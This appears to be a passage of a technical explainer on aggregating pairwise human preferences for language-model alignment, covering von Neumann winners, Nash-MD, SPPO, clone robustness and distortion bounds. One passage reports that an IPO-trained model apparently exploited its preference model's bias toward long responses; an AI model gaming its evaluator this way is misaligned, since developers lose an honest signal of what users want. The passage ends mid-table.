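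A language model that answers many questions is more like the lunch group than the presidential election. But users may object if two people ask the same question and get different answers. The difference matters little if the answers are poems in two styles, but it could be unacceptable for medical advice.

### Strength of preference

The von Neumann winner, like the Condorcet winner, does not depend on the size of each win. If the only candidates are the earlier gamble and the steady policy, and raters always prefer the higher return, the von Neumann winner chooses the gamble every time, even though the gamble can return −100.

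The existence proof works for any pair score that changes sign when the policies swap places. A designer who knows the size of each win could therefore use that size as the pair score instead of the margin. If the pair score is the difference in rewards, the steady policy beats the gamble by 40.6, and a von Neumann winner is a policy with the highest expected reward.

Comparisons alone don't provide this information. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries are optimal in a precise sense when rules are judged by how much welfare they can lose. That supports using them when nobody can measure the strength of preferences, but it doesn't justify ignoring reliable information about a disaster like the gamble's.

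### Whether the mixture preserves minority preferences

Liu and colleagues argue that a von Neumann winner can preserve minority preferences because it gives several responses when no Condorcet winner exists, whereas a policy that maximizes a fitted reward would usually return only one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to games whose payoffs are other functions of the win probability. If the solution always lies within the Smith set, it must be a mixture whenever that set has more than one member. The paper concludes that such methods preserve the diversity of human preferences "at least partially".

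Whether the von Neumann winner mixes responses depends on whether there is a cycle, not on how many people disagree. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two of five raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, and the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner always gives it, although two raters rank it last.

A mixture can also result from having too few raters. In the model Liu and colleagues use, a small panel that judges many responses often has no Condorcet winner even if the whole population does. In that case, the mixture would tend to disappear as the panel grew.

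Even when a cycle exists, the weights don't match the support for each response. In the five-rater example, A and C are each the first choice of two raters, but A's weight is 0.2 and C's is 0.6. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also argues that a single fixed response can't represent a lack of consensus, but it aims for a policy that reflects the sizes of the groups of raters. The simplest such policy gives each response in proportion to how many raters rank it first, so it gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Its win probability is 0.48 against A, 0.58 against B and 0.48 against C, so proportional representation lowers the guaranteed win probability here only from 0.5 to 0.48.

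## Training a policy towards the von Neumann winner

We can calculate the von Neumann winner's weights from the three pairwise margins when there are three policies, and a computer can find them by linear programming when there are a few thousand. Both methods need the full preference matrix, which nobody can write out for a realistic set of policies.

### Too many policies to list

Gilbert and colleagues point out that the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million policies and 550 billion pairs of policies. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses to a single prompt.

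Ordinary reinforcement learning handles such large numbers of policies by planning one step at a time. It solves the last decision first, replaces it with the value of the best choice, and works backwards. This is valid for expected reward because the best choice in one branch doesn't depend on what happens in the others, but with win probabilities the best choice can depend on the other branches.

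Suppose a coin toss ends half of all runs with a return of 0. In the other half, the policy chooses between a steady return of 3 and the earlier gamble, which returns 4 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. Raters always prefer the higher return. At the moment of choice, the gamble beats the steady return with probability 0.6. But over whole runs, the plan with the steady return beats the plan with the gamble with probability 0.575, because a steady 3 always beats a rival run that ended at 0, while the gamble does so only 60% of the time. A planner that works backwards therefore picks the gamble, even though the plan that includes it loses more often than it wins.

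Gilbert and Spanjaard showed in 2017 that randomization makes this problem much easier for decision trees, which lay out every possible sequence of choices and chance events. Finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. Linear programming can find the best randomized plan in time polynomial in the tree's size, because a randomized plan can be described by its probability of reaching each branch, and these probabilities obey linear equations. The tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this result helps more with short problems than with long ones.

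### Building up a list of opponents

Planning becomes easy again if the opponent stays fixed. Each outcome's chance of winning against that opponent is then an ordinary reward, as with the Borda score, so standard methods can find a best response, a policy with the highest win probability against the opponent.

The double-oracle method, which Gilbert and co-authors applied to this problem in 2015, uses best responses to avoid listing every policy:

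1. Start with a short list of policies.
2. Find the von Neumann winner of the list.
3. Find the best response to it among all policies.
4. If the best response doesn't beat it, stop. Otherwise, add the best response to the list and return to step 2.

In the five-rater example, if the list starts with only A, the method adds C and then B, and stops with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In a large problem, it may stop after adding a tiny fraction of the policies. But Gilbert and colleagues note that the method has to store every policy in the mixture and needs the environment's probabilities in advance.

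Their 2016 method removes both requirements by adapting fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951. In each round, fictitious play chooses the best response to the average of all its past choices. Starting from A in the five-rater example, and keeping the current policy when there is a tie, it chooses C five times, then B three times, then A seven times, after which the runs get longer. After 134 rounds, the average is 0.17 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.60 for C, and no policy beats this average with a probability above 0.51. But in the last 68 of those rounds, it chose C 50 times and then B 18 times.

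The adapted version assumes that preferences depend only on a run's final state, so it represents its opponents by the share of past runs that ended in each state instead of storing past policies. It learns the best response by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Gilbert and colleagues prove that this version converges to a policy close to the optimum.

### Two learners, then one

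Fictitious play swings between extremes because each best response puts all its weight on one policy. A learner can instead adjust its weights gradually. Dudík and colleagues took this approach in 2015 by making two learners play each other. A learner's regret is the extra reward the best single policy would have earned against the same opponents. If both learners' regret per round falls to zero, their average policies approach the von Neumann winner. The first of their three algorithms needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. The time and memory for the other two grow only with the logarithm of that number, provided they can call a program that solves classification problems.

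Wang and colleagues extended the two-player approach to tasks with many steps. They give each player a separate copy of the environment, so neither player's actions affect the other's run. A rater then compares the two runs, and the preferred run receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. Any equilibrium of this game gives a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

If preferences depend only on the final state, each player can run an existing algorithm for rewards that change arbitrarily between runs. If the algorithm's regret after K runs is at most β√K, Wang and colleagues' bound is 16β²/ε² runs to find a policy that no rival beats by more than ε. With β = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 640,000 comparisons. When preferences depend on the whole run, Wang and colleagues use a different method, which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment.

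Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one learner is enough. Their argument uses the symmetry of the game:

1. Two copies of the same learning algorithm start with the same policy.
2. Swapping the players only reverses the sign of the margin. Each copy therefore earns the same reward for any policy it might choose.
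3. With the same policy and the same rewards, both copies make the same update, so they are still identical in the next round.

The second copy always does the same thing as the first, so the learner can play against itself. This halves the number of models to store and avoids the instability of training two large networks against each other.

The guarantee for the average policy follows from the definition of regret. Let p₁ to p_T be the policies that the learner plays. Its reward in every round is 0, because that is any policy's margin against itself. A fixed policy i would have earned M(i, p₁) + … + M(i, p_T), and this total can't exceed the regret. Dividing by T gives

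M(i, average of p₁ to p_T) ≤ regret / T

As regret per round falls to zero, so does the largest margin by which any policy beats the average.

### The current policy circles while the average settles

A common self-play rule multiplies each policy's weight by exp(η × its win probability against the current mixture) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. η sets the size of the update. In this example, η = 5 and the five-rater policies start with equal weights.

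A wins against the equal mixture with probability 0.567, B with 0.433 and C with 0.5. The update therefore shifts weight from B to A. The new mixture contains less of B, the only policy that A beats, so A's win probability falls to 0.537 while C's rises to 0.522. After another update, C has the highest win probability, at 0.539, and starts to gain weight from the others.

| Round | A | B | C | Best rival's win probability |
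|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.537 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.545 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.580 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.654 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.566 |
| **Average of rounds 1–20** | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.511 |

The weight moves from A to C to B and back to A, and the swings grow. The average over the first 20 rounds is still close to the von Neumann winner.

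A smaller η slows the circling but doesn't stop it. To see why, consider the sum

0.2 log w(A) + 0.2 log w(B) + 0.6 log w(C)

which is highest when the weights w are those of the von Neumann winner. Each update adds η times the von Neumann winner's win probability against the current mixture, which is η/2 here, and subtracts the logarithm of the rescaling factor. That logarithm is greater than η/2 unless all three policies have the same win probability. The sum therefore falls at every update, and the current policy drifts towards the extremes.

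To use the average, a developer has to draw one of the past policies at random and follow it for the whole run. Keeping every past version of a large language model takes a lot of storage, so Munos and colleagues look for methods whose final policy converges. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the past policy that did best on validation data, although their theorem's guarantee covers only the average.

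### A penalty that brings the final policy to rest

The usual penalty for straying from a reference policy is a constant τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference's. Munos and colleagues apply this penalty to both players and prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the probability of response i is proportional to

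(reference probability of i) × exp(win probability of i against the equilibrium / τ)

The penalty also changes the target. The next table gives the equilibrium for the five-rater example when the reference gives each response equally often.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.521 |
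| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.567 |

With a KL penalty of weight τ, some rivals can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. A rival's win probability can exceed one half by at most τ times the difference between its KL divergence from the reference policy and the equilibrium's. The guarantee is therefore weakest against rivals that differ most from the reference. The equilibrium also can't include a response that the reference never gives, however much raters like it.

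The penalty damps the circling because the learner moves its policy part of the way back to the reference before each update. With τ = 0.1 and η = 5, ten updates of self-play on the five-rater matrix bring every weight within 0.003 of its equilibrium value, without averaging.

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also moves the opponent part of the way back to the reference. They prove that after T updates with suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

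8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. With τ = 0.02, it takes about two million. A weaker penalty brings the target closer to the true von Neumann winner but makes the guaranteed convergence much slower. Munos and colleagues note that the simpler rule, which leaves the opponent unchanged, also converges. But its guaranteed speed depends on the reference policy's smallest probability, which is tiny for a language model.

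Two methods from 2025 improve on Nash-MD's guarantee by looking ahead. In the five-rater example, the ordinary update changes equal weights to 0.45, 0.23 and 0.32. A look-ahead method treats this result as a trial policy. It calculates the win probabilities against that policy, then uses them to update the original equal weights, which gives 0.41, 0.21 and 0.38. A gains less than in the ordinary update because it wins less often against the trial policy than against the equal weights. The sum of logarithms above rises from −1.10 to −1.07, whereas the ordinary update lowers it to −1.14.

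Zhou, Fazel and Du use this idea in *Extragradient Preference Optimization* (2025), as do Tiapkin and colleagues in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (2025). Both papers prove that the final policy's distance from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor with each additional round, which in the long run is far faster than Nash-MD's bound.

### Tests with cycles built in

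Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on a task with three options and a known preference cycle. Three groups of raters each care about only one pair of options, and changing the sizes of the groups changes the von Neumann winner. Groups of 20%, 20% and 60% can produce the same margins as the five-rater matrix. They compared self-play with a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons during training, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for 50 million steps in both cases.

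Self-play came very close to the von Neumann winner across a range of group sizes. The reward-model baseline typically settled on a single option, even though its bonus for random behaviour was 100 times larger than self-play's. Updating the reward model less often made the baseline settle too early on an arbitrary option, and updating it more often made training unstable.

The reported figure for each method is its average choice over all of training. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem about averages, but a policy that cycled throughout training could have produced the same result.

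A second test shows such circling. A simulated four-legged robot moves around a flat surface, and each final position loses to positions up to 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. Raters also prefer positions farther from the centre, up to a limit. By symmetry, the von Neumann winner should spread its final positions evenly around a ring. During training, the robot repeatedly swept around a circle of radius 10. Its average behaviour was roughly right, but stopping training at any moment would have produced a robot that favoured one direction.

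### Results with language models

The experiments on Nash-MD and its best-known successor date from 2023 and 2024. Newer language models outperform the ones trained in those experiments, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the scores.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge them in pairs. The version of Nash-MD whose opponent stayed closest to the current policy did best. It beat the reward-model baseline with probability 0.598 and plain self-play with probability 0.592. It also beat each of the other 11 models, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

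The models below the winner form a small cycle. The reward-model baseline beats self-play with probability 0.511, self-play beats one of the averaged policies with probability 0.512, and that policy beats the baseline with probability 0.510. These probabilities are so close to one half that the cycle may be noise, and it doesn't affect the choice of winner either way.

A model trained only to beat the starting model lost to the reward-model baseline 85% of the time. This is only weak evidence against training for a single fixed opponent, because the model was also worse than the baseline at beating the starting model (94% versus 99%), the task it was trained for. Munos and colleagues say that their experiments don't aim to show that one approach is superior. The methods learned from different models of the raters, and the team did not tune each method separately.

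Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the self-play rule to larger-scale training. Their method, SPPO, works in rounds. The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and a small preference model called PairRM compares them. SPPO then trains the model on the best and worst responses so that

log(new probability / old probability) ≈ η × (win probability − 1/2)

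A response that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half becomes less likely.

The convergence theorem covers the average policy over many rounds of small updates, whereas Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and reported the latest model after each. They also set η to 1,000. In the five-rater example, one full update of that size would put practically all the weight on A. A low learning rate and a single pass through each set of prompts presumably kept the model far from such extremes.

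"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" compares SPPO with repeated rounds of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which doesn't. All three methods started from Mistral 7B and generated new responses in each round. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

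| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |

Another team's model, trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point, reached 26.39%.

### Cycles or fresh data

SPPO's lead doesn't show that handling cycles improves language models. DPO assumes that no cycles exist, yet it achieved most of the first-round gain. IPO doesn't assume this, and Wu and colleagues say that repeated IPO can also find the von Neumann winner, but it performed worst. They attribute SPPO's advantage over DPO and IPO to its training objective, which pushes the probability of each response towards its own target. DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses' probabilities, so the better response may not become more likely.

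Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They estimated win probabilities from only the best and worst of the five responses. Two responses can't form a cycle, but the final win rate was 28.26%, almost the same as with all five. PairRM still used all five responses to choose the best and worst, but it chose them by average score, which always produces a ranking.

The final IPO model beat the final SPPO model in direct comparisons judged by PairRM, whose preferences define the game. This suggests that SPPO's advantage in other evaluations did not come from finding the von Neumann winner. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses, which is plausible, since IPO's responses were about 28% longer. If they are right, the policy that does best in the game is not the one users would want, and improving the preference model matters more than finding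 a better way to solve the game.

The evidence for fresh data is stronger. In robot-control tasks where a true reward determined every preference, so that single runs couldn't form a cycle, Swamy and colleagues' self-play matched or outperformed the reward-model baseline. When they stopped updating the reward model partway through training, the baseline's performance consistently declined. Self-play has no reward model to go out of date, because it compares each run with the policy's own recent runs. But it is more vulnerable to raters' random errors, which a reward model averages out, and it did noticeably worse in some of the noisy tasks.

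Using fresh data is also hard to separate from handling cycles. A fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda score. If it is fitted to comparisons between the current policy's own responses, it ranks them by their win probability against that policy, which is the reward that self-play uses. A developer who refits the reward model often enough, and changes the policy only slightly each time, is therefore doing something close to self-play. Swamy and colleagues suggest that such a method may also find the von Neumann winner on average, but frequent refitting made training unstable in their three-option task.

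## The four definitions applied to the same comparisons

All four definitions of the best policy start from the same data. Each policy has a row of win probabilities, one for every opponent, and each definition summarizes that row differently:

- A Condorcet winner's win probability is above one half against every rival.
- A Copeland winner has the largest number of win probabilities above one half.
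- A Borda winner has the highest mean.
- A von Neumann winner has the highest minimum, if randomized policies count as candidates. That minimum is always one half.

A claim that one policy "agrees best with human comparisons" can therefore mean that it wins a majority against the most rivals, that it wins the largest share of comparisons, or that it does best against its toughest rival. If one policy beats all the others and the win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, that policy is best in all three senses. Otherwise, different policies can be best in different senses.

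### Five policies and two answers

Dudík and colleagues built a five-policy matrix on which the definitions disagree. Each cell gives the row policy's win probability against the column policy. In the mean, a policy's match against itself counts as a tie.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rivals beaten | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.455 | 0.025 |
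| **Policy 2** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.25 |
| **Policy 3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.25 |
| **Policy 4** | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.540 | 0.25 |
| **Policy 5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.445 | 0.25 |
| **Equal mix of 1, 2 and 3** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.508 | 2 | 0.505 | 0.50 |

No policy beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. Policy 4 is the Copeland winner because it beats the most rivals, and the Borda winner because it has the highest mean. The von Neumann winner is the equal mix of policies 1, 2 and 3.

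Policy 4 gets no weight because its narrow wins over policies 2 and 3 don't make up for its heavy loss to policy 1. The equal mix beats policy 4 with probability 0.517. No other von Neumann winner can include policy 4. The equal mix beats policies 4 and 5 and ties with the rest, so it beats any mixture that contains policy 4.

The mix gives up some average performance in return for its guarantee. Policy 4 wins 54% of the time against a randomly drawn opponent, while the mix wins 50.5%. Against policy 1, policy 4 wins only 25% of the time and the mix wins 50%. The mean is the better guide if the opponents are known in advance, as on a fixed benchmark, but the minimum matters more if a competitor can study the policy before choosing an opponent for it.

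Policy 4's weight in the von Neumann winner is also sensitive to small changes in its win probabilities. If it beat policies 2 and 3 with probability 0.63 instead of 0.60, its weight would rise from 0 to about 0.4, and policy 2 would drop out of the mixture. Policy 4 would still be the Copeland and Borda winner.

This matters when researchers use the mixture to decide which candidates are good. Ma and colleagues, for example, compare AI agents in different contexts and treat the agents with positive weight as the winners. Without the penalty they add to the game, this rule would exclude policy 4, even though it has the best average of the five.

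### Adding copies of a policy

A clone is an exact copy of a candidate policy, so it has the same win probability against every other candidate and ties with the original. Copying a policy adds no information about what raters prefer, so it seems reasonable to require that it doesn't change the winner. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, trace this requirement, called independence of clones, to a 1987 paper by Tideman.

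The Copeland winner fails the test with a single copy. In the five-rater example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie with one win each. If we add a copy of A, C becomes the sole Copeland winner, because it beats both versions of A and every other candidate has only one win. Likewise, a copy of B makes A the winner, and a copy of C makes B the winner. Anyone who can add a candidate can therefore choose the winner by copying the policy that their favourite beats.

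Counting ties differently doesn't solve the problem. If a tie counts as half a win, A has 1.5 points and C still wins with 2. If a tie counts as a full win, A, its copy and C all have 2 points, but B, which used to tie with A and C, falls behind. Dudík and colleagues find the same instability in a larger example under three ways of handling ties.

The Borda winner takes longer to change. The next table gives the Borda scores when all candidates, including the copies, have equal weight as opponents.

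| Copies added | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 | A |
| One of A | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.533 | A |
| Two of A | 0.550 | 0.300 | 0.550 | A and C tie |
| Three of A | 0.540 | 0.280 | 0.560 | C |
| Three of C | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.500 | B |

Copying A hurts A because it adds opponents that A only ties with, whereas C beats them with probability 0.6. Three copies of C are enough to make B the winner, although B had the lowest score on the original list.

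This weakness comes from the equal weights, not from using a mean. If A and its three copies share one candidate's weight, A wins again.

The von Neumann winner passes the test without any such adjustment. A and its copies share A's original weight of 0.2, in any proportion, while B keeps 0.2 and C keeps 0.6. Adding copies of its rivals doesn't change a Condorcet winner either. If the winner itself is copied, the two versions tie, so neither is a strict Condorcet winner, but both still beat every other policy.

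### Near-duplicates in practice

Duplicates are common in large sets of policies. Dudík and colleagues point out that a policy class may contain many identical policies. For example, two decision trees can test different conditions and still lead to the same action in every context. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's answer can appear in many forms, such as paraphrases or reordered explanations. The number of versions often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses, as well as what people prefer.

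The same problem affects leaderboards. LMArena, for instance, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, adding a duplicate model can change such a ranking arbitrarily. Von Neumann winners avoid this but don't produce a ranking.

Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model lets a near-copy noticeably change the rewards of other responses, for the same reason that copies change Borda scores. Their distance-based weighting, described earlier, addresses this by giving less weight to responses with close neighbours. They prove that a sufficiently close copy then has only a small effect on the rewards.

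They also tested this on language-model answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. They fitted rewards to one dataset with added near-copies and one without, and the near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. One prompt is a small test. If the distance measure treats two different answers as near-copies, the method will give both too little weight.

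The von Neumann winner's protection also has a limit. Halpern and colleagues report that adding a near-copy of a response can change the mixture, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose X and Y are the only responses, and X beats Y with probability 0.501. The von Neumann winner always gives X. Now add a slightly reworded version of Y that beats X with probability 0.501 and loses to Y with the same probability. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so X's weight falls from 1 to one third. It would fall just as far if the winning probabilities were 0.50001.

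As before, the guarantee is much more stable than the weights. A developer who kept giving X would still win at least 49.9% of comparisons with any of the three.

### Agreement among search rankers

The five-policy matrix shows that the definitions can disagree completely, but such matrices may be rare. Dudík and colleagues checked more than a million preference matrices drawn from their simulated comparisons of web-search rankers. The von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices, and to all Copeland winners in the great majority.

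The mixtures were also small. The von Neumann winner gave positive weight to one or three rankers in the vast majority of matrices, to five in fewer than 0.03%, and never to more than five. These rankers tended to have high Copeland scores, so Dudík and colleagues suggest that fast methods for finding Copeland winners might also help to find von Neumann winners.

Much of this agreement is automatic. When the mixture contains a single ranker and there are no ties, that ranker is the Condorcet winner, so the Copeland and von Neumann winners must be the same. When three rankers form a cycle and each beats everyone else, all three are Copeland winners and all three have weight in the von Neumann winner. With a Smith set of four, the von Neumann winner must still include a Copeland winner. It can exclude all of them, as in Dudík and colleagues' example, only when the Smith set has at least five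 members.

The high rate of agreement is therefore mainly evidence that large Smith sets were rare among these rankers. It also covers only two of the definitions. The earlier examples showed that the Borda winner can differ from the other two even when there is a Condorcet winner.

### A driving study in which the von Neumann winner lost

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues asked people to compare simulated self-driving cars. They wanted to know whether comparisons on separate criteria could lead to a better policy than a single overall comparison.

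Their alternative to the von Neumann winner is the Blackwell winner. The designer specifies which combinations of results are acceptable. For example, a policy might have to win at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and at least 40% on speed against every opponent. If some randomized policy meets the requirements, it is a Blackwell winner. If none does, the Blackwell winner is the randomized policy whose worst result comes closest to meeting them. With one criterion and a target of one half, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

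The study began with five driving policies, each designed for a different style of driving. Fifty people compared all ten pairs. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride in. One policy was the overall favourite and the von Neumann winner. It also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that the researchers tried.

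Bhatia and colleagues chose two sets of acceptable results before collecting the data, and each led to a different Blackwell winner. They then asked 41 other people to compare these two randomized policies with the original five.

| Randomized policy | Share for the favourite | Share for the runner-up | Share for the other three | People who preferred it to the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Blackwell winner | 30% | 31% | 39% | 29% |
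| Second Blackwell winner | 31% | 65% | 4% | 66% |

The second Blackwell winner beat the von Neumann winner, apparently contradicting the guarantee that no mixture of the candidates can. The guarantee holds if the car draws one policy for a whole run, because its win probability is then an average of the five policies' win probabilities against the von Neumann winner, none of which was above one half.

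But the car in the study drew a new policy every 18 time steps. Two of the three test roads lasted 80 steps, so the car could switch styles several times. As in the earlier example of the car and the tree, a run that combines two policies can turn out very differently from a run of either, and the original comparisons contain no information about such combined runs. The second Blackwell winner was effectively a sixth policy. If it had been on the original list, the favourite would not have been the von Neumann winner.

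Bhatia and colleagues instead suggest that people don't judge a randomized policy by averaging over its parts. They describe one policy built for comfort and another built for speed. Each does badly on one criterion, but an equal mix does acceptably on both, and most people prefer the mix to either policy alone. This explanation is plausible if raters see enough of a policy to judge its overall behaviour. The guarantee would then no longer hold, because it assumes that each comparison is between one run of each policy.

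The evidence for the Blackwell winner is fairly weak. Twenty-seven of 41 people preferred the second version to the favourite, which gives a p-value of 0.03 on the researchers' one-sided test. But they tested two versions, and the first lost by an even larger margin. Allowing for two attempts roughly doubles the p-value to 0.06. The finding also depends on which results the designer chose as acceptable, since one choice succeeded and the other failed.

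### Information that the matrix leaves out

The Blackwell winner can use more information than the overall comparisons provide, and sometimes that information is essential. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal groups of people.

| | Reward for first group | Reward for second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Response 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Response 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
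| **Response 3** | 0 | 1 |

In any pair, half the population prefers the first response and half prefers the second, so every win probability is one half. The three responses tie under every definition, and any mixture of them is a von Neumann winner. The preference matrix does not distinguish Response 2 from the others, even though it is the obvious compromise.

Zhong and colleagues solve this by recording which group each rater belongs to. They estimate a separate reward for each group, then choose the policy that maximizes either the worse-off group's reward or the product of the groups' rewards. Both rules select response 2. The average reward is 0.5 for all three responses, so it can't separate them either.

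Group labels are not always necessary. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to work out what types of rater exist and how common they are if the preferences have a suitable structure, but one comparison from each is not enough.

### How much welfare each rule can lose

Suppose every user has a hidden utility between 0 and 1 for each response. The best response is the one with the highest average utility. A rule that uses only comparisons may choose a worse one, and its distortion is the largest possible ratio between the best average utility and the average utility of the response it chooses. A distortion of 4 means the average utility of the rule's choice is always at least a quarter of the best.

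The bounds below assume that each user follows the Bradley-Terry model. A user prefers response x to response y with probability s(u(x) − u(y)), where

s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

A larger β means that users choose more consistently.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons exaggerate small differences in utility relative to large ones. For example, suppose β is 10, 9% of users get a utility of 1 from response X and nothing from Y, and the other 91% get 0.02 from Y and nothing from X. Users in the large group prefer Y only 55% of the time, but there are so many of them that Y wins overall with probability 0.5003. All four definitions choose Y, although its average utility is 0.0182 and X's is 0.09, which is 4.9 times as high.

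For the von Neumann winner, this is nearly as bad as it can get. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves a bound by placing the S-shaped curve s between straight lines. The main steps are as follows, where x is a user's utility for the chosen response and b is the same user's utility for the best one:

1. The steepest slope of s is β/4, so s(x − b) is at most s(−b) + βx/4.
2. The curve bends upwards when the difference is negative, so s(−b) is at most 1/2 − kb, where k = 1/2 − s(−1).
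3. Averaging over users and over the policy's random choices, the von Neumann winner's win probability against the best response is at most 1/2 + (β/4) × (its average utility) − k × (the best average utility).
4. A von Neumann winner wins at least half of these comparisons, so the best average utility is at most β/(4k) times its own.

Writing out k gives a distortion of at most

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

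The same paper proves that if each user makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion, apart from terms that become negligible as β grows. The von Neumann winner is therefore close to optimal by this standard. The bound also applies to a Condorcet winner, because it is the von Neumann winner whenever it exists.

Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the distortion of the Copeland and Borda winners is at most twice this bound. Their Borda result improves on an earlier bound that grew with the square of β.

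| β | Chance of preferring a response worth 0.1 more | Bound for von Neumann | Bound for Copeland and Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The Copeland winner can do worse because it may lose to the best response. Alipour and Goyal use the fact that, when this happens, the Copeland winner still beats or ties some third response that itself beats or ties the best one. Otherwise, the best response would have a higher Copeland score. Utility can therefore drop twice, first from the best response to the third response and then from the third response to the Copeland winner.

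Their near-worst case is a three-way cycle, as in the five-rater example. All three responses tie on Copeland score, and a fixed tie-breaking order picks one with very low utility. Picking one of the three at random would avoid most of the loss in this case.

The near-worst case for Borda depends on some responses appearing as opponents more often than others. Alipour and Goyal point out that clones can produce the same effect when every candidate has equal weight.

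Part of the von Neumann winner's advantage comes from randomizing. Alipour and Goyal consider rules that always pick a single winner and round the margins to some fixed precision before using them. When β is large, every such rule has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for the von Neumann winner.

But randomizing alone does not guarantee low distortion. The simplest form of proportional representation gives each response with probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. Its distortion can grow in proportion to the number of responses, so with 100 responses, its average utility can be nearly 100 times lower than that of the best response.

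The gap between the rules can widen when the trained policy must stay close to a reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* compares each method with the best policy within the permitted distance. The von Neumann approach keeps nearly the same distortion bound as before, whereas the distortion of the reward-model approach can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of the reward-model approach has no upper bound that depends only on β.

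These figures describe worst cases, so the rule with the best figure may not produce the highest utility on ordinary data. They also depend on the noise in users' choices. If users always pick the response with the higher utility, β is infinite and the bounds no longer apply.

A different model of utility avoids this. It places users and candidates at points in a space, and a candidate is worse for a user the farther apart they are. Under this model, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that every candidate with positive weight in the von Neumann winner has a total distance from users of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12, times the lowest total of any candidate. A developer who draws one policy from the mixture and keeps it loses the guarantee of winning half the comparisons, but this bound still limits how bad that policy can be.

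### Properties side by side

In the last row of the table, the bounds assume the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5.

| | Condorcet | Copeland | Borda | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a policy's results | Whether it beats every rival | Number of rivals it beats | Average win probability | Lowest win probability |
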